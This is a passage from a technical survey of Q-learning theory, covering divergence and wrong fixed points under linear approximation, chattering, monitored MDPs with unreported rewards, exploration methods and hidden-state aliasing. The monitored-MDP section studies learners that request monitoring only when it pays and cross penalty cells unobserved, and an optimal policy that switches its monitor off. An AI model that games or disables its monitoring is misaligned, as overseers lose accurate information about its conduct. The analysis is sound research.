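This is a softmax rule, which favours actions with higher estimates. Dividing by the length of *w* means that once the weights are large, doubling them all leaves the policy as it was. Liu and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a random policy that can get from any state to any other without being locked into a fixed cycle, and step sizes of the form α/(*t* + *t*₀)^ω with ω above ½ and at most 1. They also need ε to be small enough, and κ₀ and *t*₀ large enough. With ω = 1, they then show that after some time

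$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{B_1}{(t+t_0)^{B_2\alpha}}\,\lVert w_0\rVert^2 + B_3$$

where the *B*s are constants. The influence of the starting weights dies away, and what remains is *B*₃, which does not shrink.

The theorem works because small ε and large κ₀ make the policy nearly greedy. The target uses the best action in the next state, and a nearly greedy learner almost always takes that action, so the data are almost on-policy. With on-policy data, the Bellman update for that policy shrinks the same weighted squared error that the projection uses, which removes the mismatch behind the two-room example. If the robot in that example explores with ε-greedy and ε = 0.1, it is in the left room 5% of the time, and a large *w* shrinks. With a reward of 1 for going right, this robot has a fixed point at about 5.7, while the coin-tossing robot had none.

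A bound on the weights is a much weaker result than convergence to Q*. In the zero-reward example, the robot now uses the softmax policy with ε = 0.1 and κ₀ = 5. When *w* is positive but close to zero, both actions look about equally good, so the robot behaves almost like the coin-tosser and *w* grows. When *w* is large, the robot is nearly greedy and *w* shrinks. A learner that starts with a positive weight therefore ends up at *w* ≈ 0.08, where the two effects balance, instead of at the correct value of 0. That error is harmless, but in general the theorem does not establish where in the bounded region the weights go, whether they stop moving, or how good the resulting policy is. Mehta and Meyn show that a single weight converges to some solution of the projected equation. With two weights, existing theory cannot rule out that they cycle forever, and with more than two the possibilities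 are more complicated.

### The right answer is available and the learner misses it

A learner may fail to find Q* even when its features can represent it exactly. Mehta and Meyn constructed an example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. They work with costs, so lower is better. The first of their two features is the correct Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. The second is the Q-function for a different, made-up cost.

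With a nearly greedy softmax policy (κ = 20, ε = 0.001), the projected equation has exactly two solutions, one close to (1, 0) and the other at about (0.008, 0.994). Both are stable, so a learner that comes near either will stay there. In ten runs from the same starting weights, nine went to the correct solution and one to the wrong one. Another 500 trials of 5,000 steps each started from a different point, chosen so that the outcomes would split roughly evenly, and about half ended at each solution.

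The costs in the paper show why the learner stays at the wrong solution. The states and actions are each numbered 0 and 1. At the wrong solution, the greedy policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, where the made-up costs match the real ones, 3.33 and 0.24. The learner therefore correctly predicts the total cost of its own behaviour from state 0, which is 6.56. (The paper prints 3.56 for this entry, but its costs and transition probabilities give 6.56.) The learner is wrong about action 1 in state 0, which it rarely takes. That action really costs 1.03, but the second feature was built with 4.49. Taking action 1 in both states would give a total cost of only 2.92. Exploratory steps reveal the true cost, but with ε = 0.001 they are too rare to shift the weights away from values that fit everything else.

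Purely random behaviour would have been better in this problem, because with ε = 1 the only solution is (1, 0) and the averaged learning process reaches it from any starting point. Mehta and Meyn have no theory that explains this result, and random behaviour also makes the weight in the two-room example grow without bound. So exploration that keeps the weights bounded can also keep a wrong solution in place, and there is no general rule for how much to use. They advise running the algorithm several times, estimating how well each resulting policy performs, and keeping the best, which requires a reliable performance measure.

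### A policy worse than the one it started with

DQN adds a replay buffer and a target network to the basic update. The replay buffer stores recent steps, and the learner updates on random batches from it. The target network is a copy of the weights that the learner uses to compute targets and refreshes only occasionally. A linear version of DQN shows that using both does not remove the problem.

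The test problem has two states, A and B, two actions and γ = 0.9, and the learner explores with ε = 0.05. There are again two features, and the first equals the correct Q-values. The optimal policy takes action 2 in A and action 1 in B. The weights can come to rest in three places:

| Final weights | Greedy action in A | Greedy action in B | Value of the greedy policy from A and from B |
|---|---|---|---|
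| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.58 and 1.91 |
| (0.23, −0.59) | 2 | 2 | 0.39 and −0.55 |
| (−1.07, 0.20) | 1 | switches between 1 and 2 | −1.34 and −1.52 when it is 1; −2.38 and −2.76 when it is 2 |

Linear DQN can reach any of the three from the same starting weights, depending on chance, when it uses a buffer of ten steps, batches of eight, target weights copied every eight updates and step size 2/*n*. It visits every state and action infinitely often, which would be enough for tabular Q-learning to converge.

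Learning can end with a worse policy than it started with. Suppose the initial weights are (0.1, 0), so that each estimate is a tenth of the correct value. The estimates are in the right order, so the greedy policy is optimal before learning begins. The average update then raises the first weight and lowers the second, and soon the estimate for action 2 in B exceeds the estimate for action 1. The learner then tries action 1 on only 2.5% of its visits to B. These trials make up under 2% of all its data, and the weights adapt to the other 98%, ending at (0.23, −0.59). With these weights, the learner estimates the value of action 1 in B at −0.56 and action 2 at 0.46. Their true values under its own policy are −0.11 and −0.55.

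Repeated runs would at least reveal this problem, since some of them end at (1, 0), but they do not always help. In another example with two states and two actions, but different features, rewards and transition probabilities, linear Q-learning has a single fixed point, at weights of about (−2.05, −2.75), and reaches it from every start. The greedy policy there is the worst of the four possible policies. It is worth −4.36 and −1.86 from the two states, while the best policy is worth −0.34 and 0.72. The features cannot represent Q* exactly in this example, but the learning curve would show no sign of a problem because both the weights and the policy converge.

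### Chattering

The last row of the table is a case of chattering, in which the greedy policy keeps switching because two estimates keep crossing. While action 1 is greedy in B, the updates pull the weights towards (−0.61, −0.14), where action 2 has the higher estimate. While action 2 is greedy, the updates pull the weights towards (−1.18, 0.69), where action 1 has the higher estimate. Each policy therefore produces data that make the other greedy. The updates push the weights back to the boundary between the two policies, where both actions have an estimate of −1.70, and the weights slide along it to (−1.07, 0.20).

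As the step sizes shrink, the weights converge to that point, but the policy keeps switching forever, with action 1 greedy at about one update in ten. The learner therefore appears to have converged if one looks only at the Q-values. The dynamics here lead to tied actions, an exception that looks like a technicality in the tabular case.

The harm from switching depends on which policies the learner switches between. In this example, switching accounts for little of the loss, because both policies wrongly take action 1 in A and even the better one is far below the optimum. If the two tied policies were both good, switching between them would lose almost no reward. For deep networks, the evidence is also mixed. Schaul and colleagues measured how quickly DQN's greedy actions change on Atari games, and they suggest that the changes may even be useful because they make the learner try different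 actions. This hypothesis concerns exploration during training, so it gives no reason to trust the policy in place when training stops.

Smoothing the policy can prevent chattering. Melo and colleagues prove this for SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the learner takes next. SARSA with linear features converges in a problem with finitely many states if a small change in the weights always produces a sufficiently small change in the policy. A greedy policy violates this condition at every tie, where an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip the action. They see little hope of keeping the guarantee while exploration fades to zero, so the learner gives up a fully greedy policy in exchange for convergence.

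### What the repairs cost

A target network is the standard fix. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that linear approximators converge when the main weights change faster than the target copy, and concludes that DQN's design features make it "not only convergent" but successful on large problems. This is too strong as a general claim. In the example of the two-room robot with a coin-tossing policy and zero rewards, if the main weight settles completely before each new copy, it settles at 1.08 times the current copy. Each copy is therefore 8% larger than the last, and the weight grows without limit. A slow target network delays divergence in this example but doesn't prevent it, so a convergence theorem must either add something else to the method or assume conditions that rule the example out.

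One such ingredient is regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero at every update. In the two-room problem with zero rewards, a pull of more than 0.1*w* stops the growth, but the weight goes to the correct value only because that value is zero. With a reward of 1 for going right, the correct Q-value for going right is 10 in both rooms. A pull of 0.2*w* gives a limiting weight of 7.5 and estimates of 7.5 and 15 for the two rooms, while a pull of 2*w* gives a weight of 0.39 and estimates of 0.39 and 0.79. The algorithm converges, but the strength of the pull largely determines what it converges to. Projecting the weights back into a fixed region whenever they leave it also keeps them bounded, but the limit may lie on the edge of the region and so depend on where the programmer set that edge.

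Baird's remedy was gradient descent on the squared gap between the estimate and the expected target. Because this minimises an objective, it avoids the runaway growth of the plain update. However, the exact gradient requires an average over possible next states, which a learner without a model must estimate separately. The objective can also have more than one minimum. In Mehta and Meyn's two-state problem, it has two under nearly greedy training, and the algorithm can end at either. They also discuss a variant of Q-learning that updates two sets of weights at different speeds. It converges under conditions on the features, but nobody yet fully understands the limit it reaches.

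State aggregation has the strongest guarantee. The programmer sorts the states into bins and keeps one table row per bin. The projection averages values within each bin, which cannot increase the largest error. The Bellman operator shrinks this same error, so the argument for tables still applies. Recent work also bounds how much performance is lost for a given choice of bins. However, the learner can no longer distinguish states in the same bin, which is a form of aliasing that the programmer has chosen.

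Convergence proofs also exist for neural networks. *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning* (2019) proves global convergence for a version of neural Q-learning, but the proof requires a network with far more weights than it needs. The features of such a network change very little during training, so it behaves much like a linear approximator. Two of the four neural analyses that Liu and colleagues survey assume a fixed behaviour policy that is already close to optimal, which is a strong assumption for a method meant to find a good policy.

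In practice, a deep learner that is failing in this way may not appear to diverge. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022) points out that DQN is usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales every step to roughly the same size. A weight that would otherwise have grown exponentially can then only climb slowly. The paper also reports that repeated runs of the same experiment can end with qualitatively different performance, and that when training fails it is hard to tell whether the task was too difficult for DQN or the settings were wrong.

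## What happens when some rewards are never reported?

When a reward goes unreported, the Q-learning update needs a rule for handling ⊥. Counting ⊥ as zero can make a learner settle on a bad policy even in a grid of nine cells, and so can skipping the update. Parisi and colleagues introduced the monitored Markov decision process to study such rules.

### The environment and the monitor

A monitored Markov decision process links two processes. The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, with states *s*ᵉ, actions *a*ᵉ and true rewards *r*ᵉ. The monitor has its own states *s*ᵐ, such as "owner home" and "owner out", its own actions *a*ᵐ, such as asking for feedback, and its own rewards *r*ᵐ, which often represent the cost of monitoring. At each step the learner sees both states, chooses both actions, and receives *r*ᵐ together with the output of the monitor function *M*:

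$$\hat r^{e}_t \sim M(r^{e}_t,\, s^{m}_t,\, a^{m}_t)$$

Parisi and colleagues call this output the proxy reward. It can be the true reward, some other number, or ⊥. The learner's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of *r*ᵉ + *r*ᵐ, whether or not it sees *r*ᵉ.

The robot's actions in the environment can change the monitor's state, for example when it walks out of a camera's range, but the monitor doesn't affect the true reward. A learner that uses this fact can apply what it learned about spills under supervision to times when nobody is watching. If the learner instead merges the environment's state and the monitor's state into one, its table has separate, unconnected cells for "spill, owner home" and "spill, owner out".

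The true rewards are well defined even when the learner cannot see them, so an optimal policy always exists, but it is difficult to find.

### Counting ⊥ as zero

In the three-state example of Parisi and colleagues, a learner can move between A and B or between B and C. Moving between A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and 2 in the other. Moving between B and C gives −1 in one direction and 1 in the other. Before each move, the learner can request monitoring without penalty. It observes the reward if it does and receives ⊥ otherwise.

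| Round trip | True total | Apparent total if ⊥ counts as 0 and the learner asks only on the paying leg |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | −10 + 2 = −8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Between B and C | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

If γ is large enough, the best policy is to move back and forth between B and C. A learner that counts ⊥ as zero moves between A and B, requesting monitoring when it is about to earn 2 but not when it is about to lose 10. It loses 8 on every round trip but records a gain of 2.

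The Q-values still converge, but to the correct values for a world in which unmonitored losses cost nothing.

### Five rules on a 3×3 grid

Parisi and colleagues then compared five versions of Q-learning on a 3×3 grid. The learner starts in the top-left cell and earns 1 for reaching the goal. An episode ends there or after 50 steps. The grid comes in three versions:

- **Simple:** there are no penalties. The learner can ask to see the reward of any step at a cost of 0.2.
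- **Penalty:** some cells give a reward of −10. Monitoring works as in the simple grid.
- **Button:** the penalty cells remain, but the learner can no longer ask. Monitoring is on or off at random when the episode starts, and moving down in the bottom-right cell switches it. Each step with monitoring on costs 0.2.

The best policy avoids the penalty cells and pays for as little monitoring as it can, which in the button grid means switching the monitor off on the way to the goal if it starts on. With γ = 0.99, each version of Q-learning settled on the same policies within 10,000 steps in all 100 runs:

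| Rule for ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Pays to see the goal reward | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored | Crosses penalty cells, switches monitoring on, goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Pays for monitoring in every cell | Pays for monitoring in every cell | Leaves monitoring on; acts at random when it is off |
| Two Q-tables, maximise their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Walks into the wall in the top-left cell when monitoring is on |
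| Two Q-tables, environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Never switches monitoring off |
| Learn a reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

**Counting ⊥ as zero** gives the learner a reason to monitor at the goal. A monitored step into the goal earns 0.8, which is the reward of 1 minus 0.2 for monitoring, while an unmonitored one appears to earn 0. At a penalty cell the learner has a reason not to monitor, because a monitored step earns −10.2 and an unmonitored one appears to earn 0. Replacing zero with another constant does not help. For the learner to enter the goal unmonitored in the simple grid, the constant must be at least 0.8. But then every unmonitored step counts as at least 0.8, so the learner does better by wandering than by ending the episode. With a constant of −1, it monitors at every step to avoid the −1. Parisi and colleagues tried other constants and also got poor results.

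If the learner skips the update whenever a reward is hidden, the Q-values of unmonitored actions stay at their starting values, however often it tries them. The greedy policy therefore compares learned values with arbitrary ones. In these runs the monitored actions ended with higher Q-values. If every estimate had started at 5, the unmonitored actions would have stayed at 5 and ranked above the monitored ones, whose estimates would have fallen. In the button grid the learner cannot choose monitoring action by action, so it learns nothing about the value of any move made with the monitor off.

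**Two Q-tables** make better use of the data. The learner updates one table with the environment rewards it sees and the other with the monitor rewards, which are always visible. Choosing the action whose two values have the highest sum works in the first two grids but can fail in the button grid, because each table's values are calculated as if the learner will afterwards do what is best for that table alone.

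Suppose the goal is two steps away across the penalty cells and six steps away by the safe route. In the top-left cell with monitoring on, the environment table gives "down", the first step of the safe route, a value of 0.99⁵ = 0.95. It gives walking into the wall 0.94, because that wastes one step. The monitor table leaves out the penalties, so its values are based on the quickest route to the goal. Walking into the wall delays the two-step route by one step and has a value of −0.59. Moving "down" leaves the goal three steps away across the penalty cells and has a value of −0.79. The sums are 0.35 for the wall and 0.16 for "down", so the learner walks into the wall and then faces the same choice again.

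Choosing the environment action first, and then the best monitor action for it, removes this conflict. But in the button grid, the learner can only switch monitoring off by pressing the button, which is an environment action. Pressing it does not help the learner reach the goal, so the learner never selects it when using the environment table.

**A reward model** is a second table, R̂(*s*ᵉ, *a*ᵉ), that stores the average of the rewards the learner has seen for each environment state and action. The update uses this average in place of the reward:

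$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\hat R(s^e,a^e) + r^m + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

If the owner has scored three spills at −9, −10 and −11, the model stores their average, −10. When the robot spills water while the owner is out, the update uses that average. The model doesn't take the monitor's state as an input, so it applies the same average whether or not anyone is watching.

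### Three conditions for convergence

Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this reward model converges to an optimal policy in any finite problem that meets three conditions. The step sizes must also meet the usual conditions, and the learner must try everything infinitely often while becoming greedy in the limit.

- The learner can get from any joint state to any other (*ergodicity*).
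- For every environment state and action, there is some monitor state and action in which the learner can see the reward (*an ergodic monitor function*).
- Every number that the monitor shows is the true reward (*truthfulness*).

Under the first two conditions, a learner that keeps exploring sees a reward for every environment state and action infinitely often. Truthfulness ensures that these rewards are correct, so their averages should approach the true means. The reward model is wrong at first, but its error shrinks to zero, and the update becomes equivalent to one made with every reward visible.

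Clipping rewards, a common practice in reinforcement learning, violates the third condition. If the monitor in the three-state example clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the −10 becomes −1 and the 2 becomes 1. Both round trips then appear to total 0, even if the learner requests monitoring at every step.

The conditions guarantee convergence, but they don't guarantee that it will be fast. Parisi and colleagues compared the reward model with an "oracle" version of Q-learning that receives every true reward. The oracle was always faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap grew with more complicated monitors, because the learner had to spend more time getting into a position to observe the rewards.

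### Weighting the reported rewards

Statisticians who work with incomplete data often use inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to observations that are less likely to be recorded. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, applies this idea to Q-learning in Theorem 2. If *m* is 1 when the reward arrives and 0 when it does not, and *p* is the probability that it arrives given the state and action, the update becomes

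$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\frac{m\,r}{p} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose one action always earns 1, but the learner sees this reward only 20% of the time. Another always earns 0.5, and the learner sees it 80% of the time. If the learner counts ⊥ as zero, the average rewards appear to be 0.2 and 0.4, so it picks the worse action. Weighting divides each reported reward by the probability of seeing it, so 1 becomes 1/0.2 = 5 and 0.5 becomes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the update. The averages are then correct, at 0.2 × 5 = 1 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

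Theorem 2 requires *p* to stay above some positive number, and the chance of a report must not depend on the reward once the state and action are fixed. It also places a condition called "relative ignorability" on any hidden parts of the state. Bleile's proof is brief, and the paper's simulation has a hidden state variable but no missing rewards.

The weights make the targets noisier. In the example, the first action always earns exactly 1, but its weighted reward is either 0 or 5, with a standard deviation of 2. With only 1% of rewards reported, the standard deviation would be about 10. A reward model would learn the correct value from a single report. The two methods are closely related, though. If the learner estimates *p* as the share of visits to a cell that produced a report, the average weighted reward over all visits to the cell equals the average of the reported rewards, which is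 what the reward model stores.

Weighting also cannot solve the button grid as it stands, because the formula divides by *p*, which is zero in every cell when the monitor is off. The reward model avoids this problem by pooling data across monitor states.

### When the report depends on the reward

In the plant-watering example, watering earns the robot +1 on the 70% of days when the soil is dry and −1 on the others, an average of 0.4, while doing nothing earns 0. If the owner always complains when the robot waters wet soil but praises only 40% of the good waterings, the robot receives +1 on 28% of its waterings, −1 on 30%, and ⊥ on the remaining 42%.

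The owner reports a reward after 58% of all waterings, so the weighted update divides each reported reward by 0.58. The average is then (0.28 − 0.30)/0.58 = −0.03, and the robot stops watering. A reward model gives the same −0.03. The correct update would divide each reward by the chance that the owner reports it, which is 0.4 for +1 and 1 for −1, giving 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. But the robot can't work out these chances because it can't tell which silences followed good waterings.

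No amount of data can solve this. Imagine a second household where the soil is dry on only 48% of days, and the owner comments on 58% of waterings regardless of the result. This robot also receives +1 on 28% of its waterings, −1 on 30% and ⊥ on 42%. The data from the two households have the same distribution, but the robot should water the plant in the first and leave it alone in the second.

This example also shows a gap in the proof by Parisi and colleagues. Their monitor function takes the true reward as an input, so it can hide good rewards more often than bad ones and still meet all three conditions. The proof assumes that the average observed reward approaches the true mean. That holds if each state-action pair always gives the same reward, as in the basic grids, or if the reported rewards are a fair sample. Bleile states the missing requirement explicitly.

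### Why optimistic exploration stalls

Even when all the conditions hold, the learner has to reach the places where it can see rewards. A standard way to make a learner explore is to start every estimate too high and always take the action with the highest estimate. If an action turns out worse than estimated, its estimate falls and the learner tries something else.

In the corridor with two coins and a button that gives a negative reward, the learner never corrects its high estimate for the small coin, because it observes ⊥ instead of the coin's reward. It does observe the negative reward for pressing the button, so its estimate for pressing falls. The learner therefore learns to avoid the only action that would reveal what the coins are worth.

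Adding a reward model does not break this cycle, because the model is inaccurate until the learner has seen some rewards, and exploration depends on Q-values computed from the model. Posterior sampling, which picks a plausible version of the world at random and acts optimally for it, has the same problem. Whichever coin is larger, the best plan is to collect it without pressing the button, so posterior sampling never presses the button.

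*Beyond Optimism*, by Parisi and colleagues, separates exploration from the Q-values. To reach the state-action pair it has visited least, the learner uses a *successor function*, an extra Q-table for that pair. The reward in this table is 1 when the learner visits that pair and 0 otherwise. The learner can calculate this reward itself, so it is never missing, and ordinary Q-learning can learn the route.

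They prove that the share of time spent exploring goes to zero while the number of visits to every pair grows without limit, provided that the average number of steps to reach any pair is bounded. If |*S*||*A*| is the number of pairs, *D* the bound on the average number of steps and *b* the exploration threshold, the expected share of the first *t* steps spent exploring is less than

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,D}{t}\left(\frac{\log t}{b} + 1\right)$$

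The button grid has 9 cells, 2 monitor states and 4 actions, which makes 72 state-action pairs. With *D* = 20 and *b* = 1, the bound is about 2% after a million steps. After 10,000 steps it is above 100%, so it is uninformative.

Parisi and colleagues compared this method with five other exploration rules, giving all six a reward model. They used several small environments and five monitors. One monitor randomly hid nonzero rewards half the time. The other four showed rewards only if the learner accepted a penalty for asking, pressed a button, found whichever expert was available, or performed a sequence of monitor actions in the right order. Over 100 runs per setting, only the visit-directed method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimistic exploration worked best in deterministic environments with visible rewards, but even random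 hiding made it settle on inferior policies.

The method needs one successor table per pair, so the button grid would need 72 tables with 72 entries each. It also visits every pair repeatedly, including those already known to be harmful. This is acceptable in a simulation, but a physical robot would have to keep spilling water. The convergence proof also does not cover worlds with irreversible actions.

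### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the learner does, for instance because a room has no camera. The learner then cannot distinguish between problems that differ only in those rewards. This does not matter if, for example, a hidden reward must lie between −1 and 1 and an alternative in the same one-step choice gives a reward of 2, because the alternative is best in every version. Following the original framework, Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a problem solvable if some policy is optimal for all the indistinguishable versions, and unsolvable otherwise.

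When Parisi and colleagues introduced the framework, they also proposed a worst-case objective for unsolvable problems. The learner should find the policy that would be optimal if every reward it can never see took the lowest possible value. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with three paths. One leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the learner never sees the outcome of the third. Under the worst-case policy, the learner takes the gold, even if the third path leads to the treasure.

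The paper introduces the first algorithm designed for this objective. Unlike Q-learning, it estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from data and then computes a policy from those estimates. To encourage exploration, it adds a bonus to each estimate that shrinks as the number of observations grows. If a reward is never visible, it is never observed, so the bonus doesn't shrink and the learner keeps returning to look. To stop this, the method assigns the lowest possible reward to every state-action pair whose reward it has not seen. But this also discourages visits to pairs whose reward would eventually appear.

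The method therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes the learner follows the pessimistic estimates. In "observe" episodes it ignores the task and seeks rewards it has not yet seen. After *n* failed attempts to see a reward, it uses an upper estimate of the chance of success on the next attempt:

$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

With β = 3, this estimate is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The number of observe episodes grows logarithmically, so the learner spends a shrinking share of its time observing.

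The paper proves that, with high probability, the policy is within ε of the worst-case optimum at all but a limited number of steps. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, that number is

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

where *H* is the maximum length of an episode and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. The factor 1/ρ reflects a real cost. If a reward appears on 5% of visits, the learner needs 59 visits for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The paper also proves, for a simpler problem with no states, that essentially no method can avoid this factor.

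One test of the method used a grid where a treasure chest gives 1, a snake gives −10, and some cells have rewards that are never visible. Over 30 runs, the method reached the worst-case optimum, even when the monitor showed only 5% of the visible rewards. Telling the learner in advance how the monitor works reduced the number of steps by 30%. The visit-directed method from *Beyond Optimism* kept walking through the cells with hidden rewards, because its random initial estimates of those rewards never changed. On 48 further benchmarks, the new method did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

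The worst-case assumption is exactly right in this test because the unseen cells have a true reward of −10, the lowest in the problem. If their true reward were 0, the learner would make the same detours for no benefit. The paper notes that the visit-directed method converges in unsolvable problems if its initial reward estimates are pessimistic, so its failure on this grid is evidence against random initial estimates rather than against visit-directed exploration. To set pessimistic values, both methods need someone to specify how bad an unseen reward can be.

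### Filling the gaps with a neural network

Unlike a table, a neural network can infer something about rewards that are never observed, because it makes similar predictions for similar inputs. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a network as a reward model alongside a DQN, in a simulation where a robot waters eight plants in a 10×10 room. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for a wet one and −0.2 for the floor. The room has more than 10²¹ possible states, too many for a table.

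When the robot could request monitoring for a penalty of 0.2, the agent with a reward model came close to the optimal return over ten runs and soon stopped requesting it. A DQN that treated ⊥ as zero requested monitoring constantly, and one that skipped those updates requested it whenever it watered a plant. The main failures of the tabular rules therefore also occur with neural networks.

In another test, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot's observations can't rule out that plants in the right half should stay dry. Even so, the reward model predicted rewards about equally well on both sides, and the robot using it watered plants throughout the room. The robot that counted ⊥ as zero neglected the plants on the right and often watered the floor.

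The network succeeds by generalising from plants on the left to plants on the right, and such generalisation can be wrong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling next put four cacti in the right half, where watering one incurs a penalty of 1. The robot never observed this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants. They call this overgeneralisation. The network's inputs do distinguish the two, using three numbers for the type of object, (1, 1, 0) for a plant and (0, 1, 1) for a cactus. But in the monitored half the third number is always 0, so the network has no data on what a 1 there means, while a 1 in the second position has always indicated a plant. This probably explains the error.

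The paper's measure of overgeneralisation is the model's average squared error on unseen rewards divided by the same error on seen ones. This ratio was 1.004 without cacti and about 2 billion with them. The exact size of the second ratio means little because the error on seen rewards was almost zero. Its reported uncertainty is more than 30,000 times the ratio itself.

To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting weights. The cautious method repeatedly draws ten of these models and averages their *k* lowest predictions. If all ten predict 1 for watering a familiar plant, averaging only the lowest predictions still gives 1. If six predict 1 and four predict −1 for an unfamiliar plant, the average of all ten is 0.2, but the average of the lowest five is −0.6, so the robot leaves the plant alone.

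This reduced the watering of unfamiliar plants. The robot had never seen plants of type (1, 0, 0) in the monitored half. With a single reward model, it watered them about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in that half. Using the lowest five of ten predictions cut that rate to a fifth, while watering of ordinary plants rose by 17% to 30%. Using only the lowest prediction made little further difference. Averaging all ten also reduced the watering of unfamiliar plants, so some of the improvement comes from combining models.

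In this test, however, the monitored half also contained cacti, so the robot had already seen the penalty for watering them. The result does not show that caution would have prevented the original cactus error. The method works only if the models disagree about the unfamiliar case, and 500 models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

### What an experiment must be able to reveal

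*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) treats the problem more generally. The learner may never receive a reward signal, but it can estimate the reward by experiment.

She starts with a case in which learning is impossible. The learner has two actions. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the learner does not know which is which. Its observations are the same forever, whichever action it takes. If the two possibilities are equally likely and γ = 0.9, every policy has an expected return of 5, including a reward of 0.5 in the starting state. A learner that knew which action was better would get 9.5.

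Giving the learner its own expected reward at each step, which here is always 0.5, would not avoid the problem. It leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, but it hides how much return the learner loses by not knowing the world. By this measure, the highest possible return is 5, and the learner appears to have no regret, meaning no shortfall compared with a learner that knew the world from the start.

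Kosoy solves this by letting rewards depend only on differences that could show up in observations. She defines an *instrumental state* by the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. Two situations with the same probabilities count as the same state and must have the same reward. The reward must also change continuously with these probabilities, and a random mixture of two states must have the average of their rewards.

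Under these conditions, she proves that there is always an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The experiment is a policy that eventually stops, followed by a rule for scoring what the learner observed. The learner may have to give up some reward to run it. In one of her examples, a machine shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening the shutter shows the result but ruins it, so the learner has to keep the shutter closed most of the time.

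This generalises the requirement that every reward be visible somewhere. In a monitored problem, the agent can see a reward only by getting the monitor to show it, while Kosoy's experiments can use any observation. For example, a robot sorting gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is but does not know which metal is heavier. It can find out by weighing a ball, even though no monitor ever reports a reward. If no experiment can distinguish two possibilities that require different actions, the programmer must supply an assumption. The worst-case method assumes a lowest possible reward, and the neural network assumes that similar objects have similar rewards. The data cannot confirm either assumption for the rewards that stay hidden.

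An informative experiment must also not lose too much reward. For fully visible states, Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret that includes the expected length of the experiment. As γ approaches 1, the bound shrinks roughly as the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root in her corresponding result for visible rewards. The bound also depends on how much a bad starting state can reduce total future reward, so it isn't useful for a world where one mistake during an experiment can cause a permanent loss.

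## What does Q-learning converge to when the reward depends on a hidden variable?

The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning does not cover the plant-watering robot if the robot cannot see whether the soil is wet and wet soil tends to stay wet for several days. The robot's estimates can still converge, but the values they converge to may depend on how it behaved while gathering data. An action can therefore look best while the robot rarely takes it and stop looking best once the robot takes it often.

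Aliasing causes the problem. It occurs when two or more states of the world produce the same observation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* also calls this "perceptual aliasing", "incomplete perception" and "hidden state". The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which combines an ordinary Markov decision process with hidden states *s* and a rule that determines which observation *x* the learner gets in each state. A Q-learner that treats the observation as the state has one table row for each *x*, so all hidden states that produce *x* share that row.

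### Averaging over the hidden states

Suppose the behaviour policy is fixed, depends only on the current observation, and gives every action a positive probability. Let *w*_π(*s* | *x*, *a*) be the long-run fraction of updates to the cell (*x*, *a*) that happen in hidden state *s*. In that hidden state, the average target is r̄(*s*, *a*) plus the discounted value of the next observation. The average target for the whole cell is the weighted sum of these, and the estimate stops drifting when it equals that sum:

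$$Q(x,a) = \sum_s w_\pi(s\mid x,a)\left[\bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(x',a')\right]$$

The right-hand side is a contraction, just as the Bellman operator is, so for each behaviour policy there is exactly one solution.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that Q-learning converges to this solution with probability 1. In addition to the usual conditions, they assume that the hidden process is ergodic, so that the long-run fractions exist, and that the step sizes never increase. They first consider a learner that accumulates its updates over a long batch of steps before applying them. Within a long enough batch, the hidden states occur in nearly their long-run proportions. They then show that updating at every step makes no difference in the limit.

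The noise therefore only has to average out over time, and need not have mean zero given the past. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, use this idea to prove a theorem whose statement involves no hidden states. The learner must visit every cell infinitely often and use step sizes of roughly one over the number of visits. In each cell, the running average of the rewards and the frequencies of the next observations must converge. Q-learning then converges to the solution of a Bellman equation that uses those limits. The hidden cause could be the unobserved state of a POMDP, the rounding of a continuous state, or other learners in the same environment.

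If the soil is dry on 70% of days whatever the robot does, the estimate for watering still converges to 0.4, even if dry and wet days come in long runs. If watering makes wet soil more likely, the proportions of dry and wet days depend on the robot's policy, and so does the limit.

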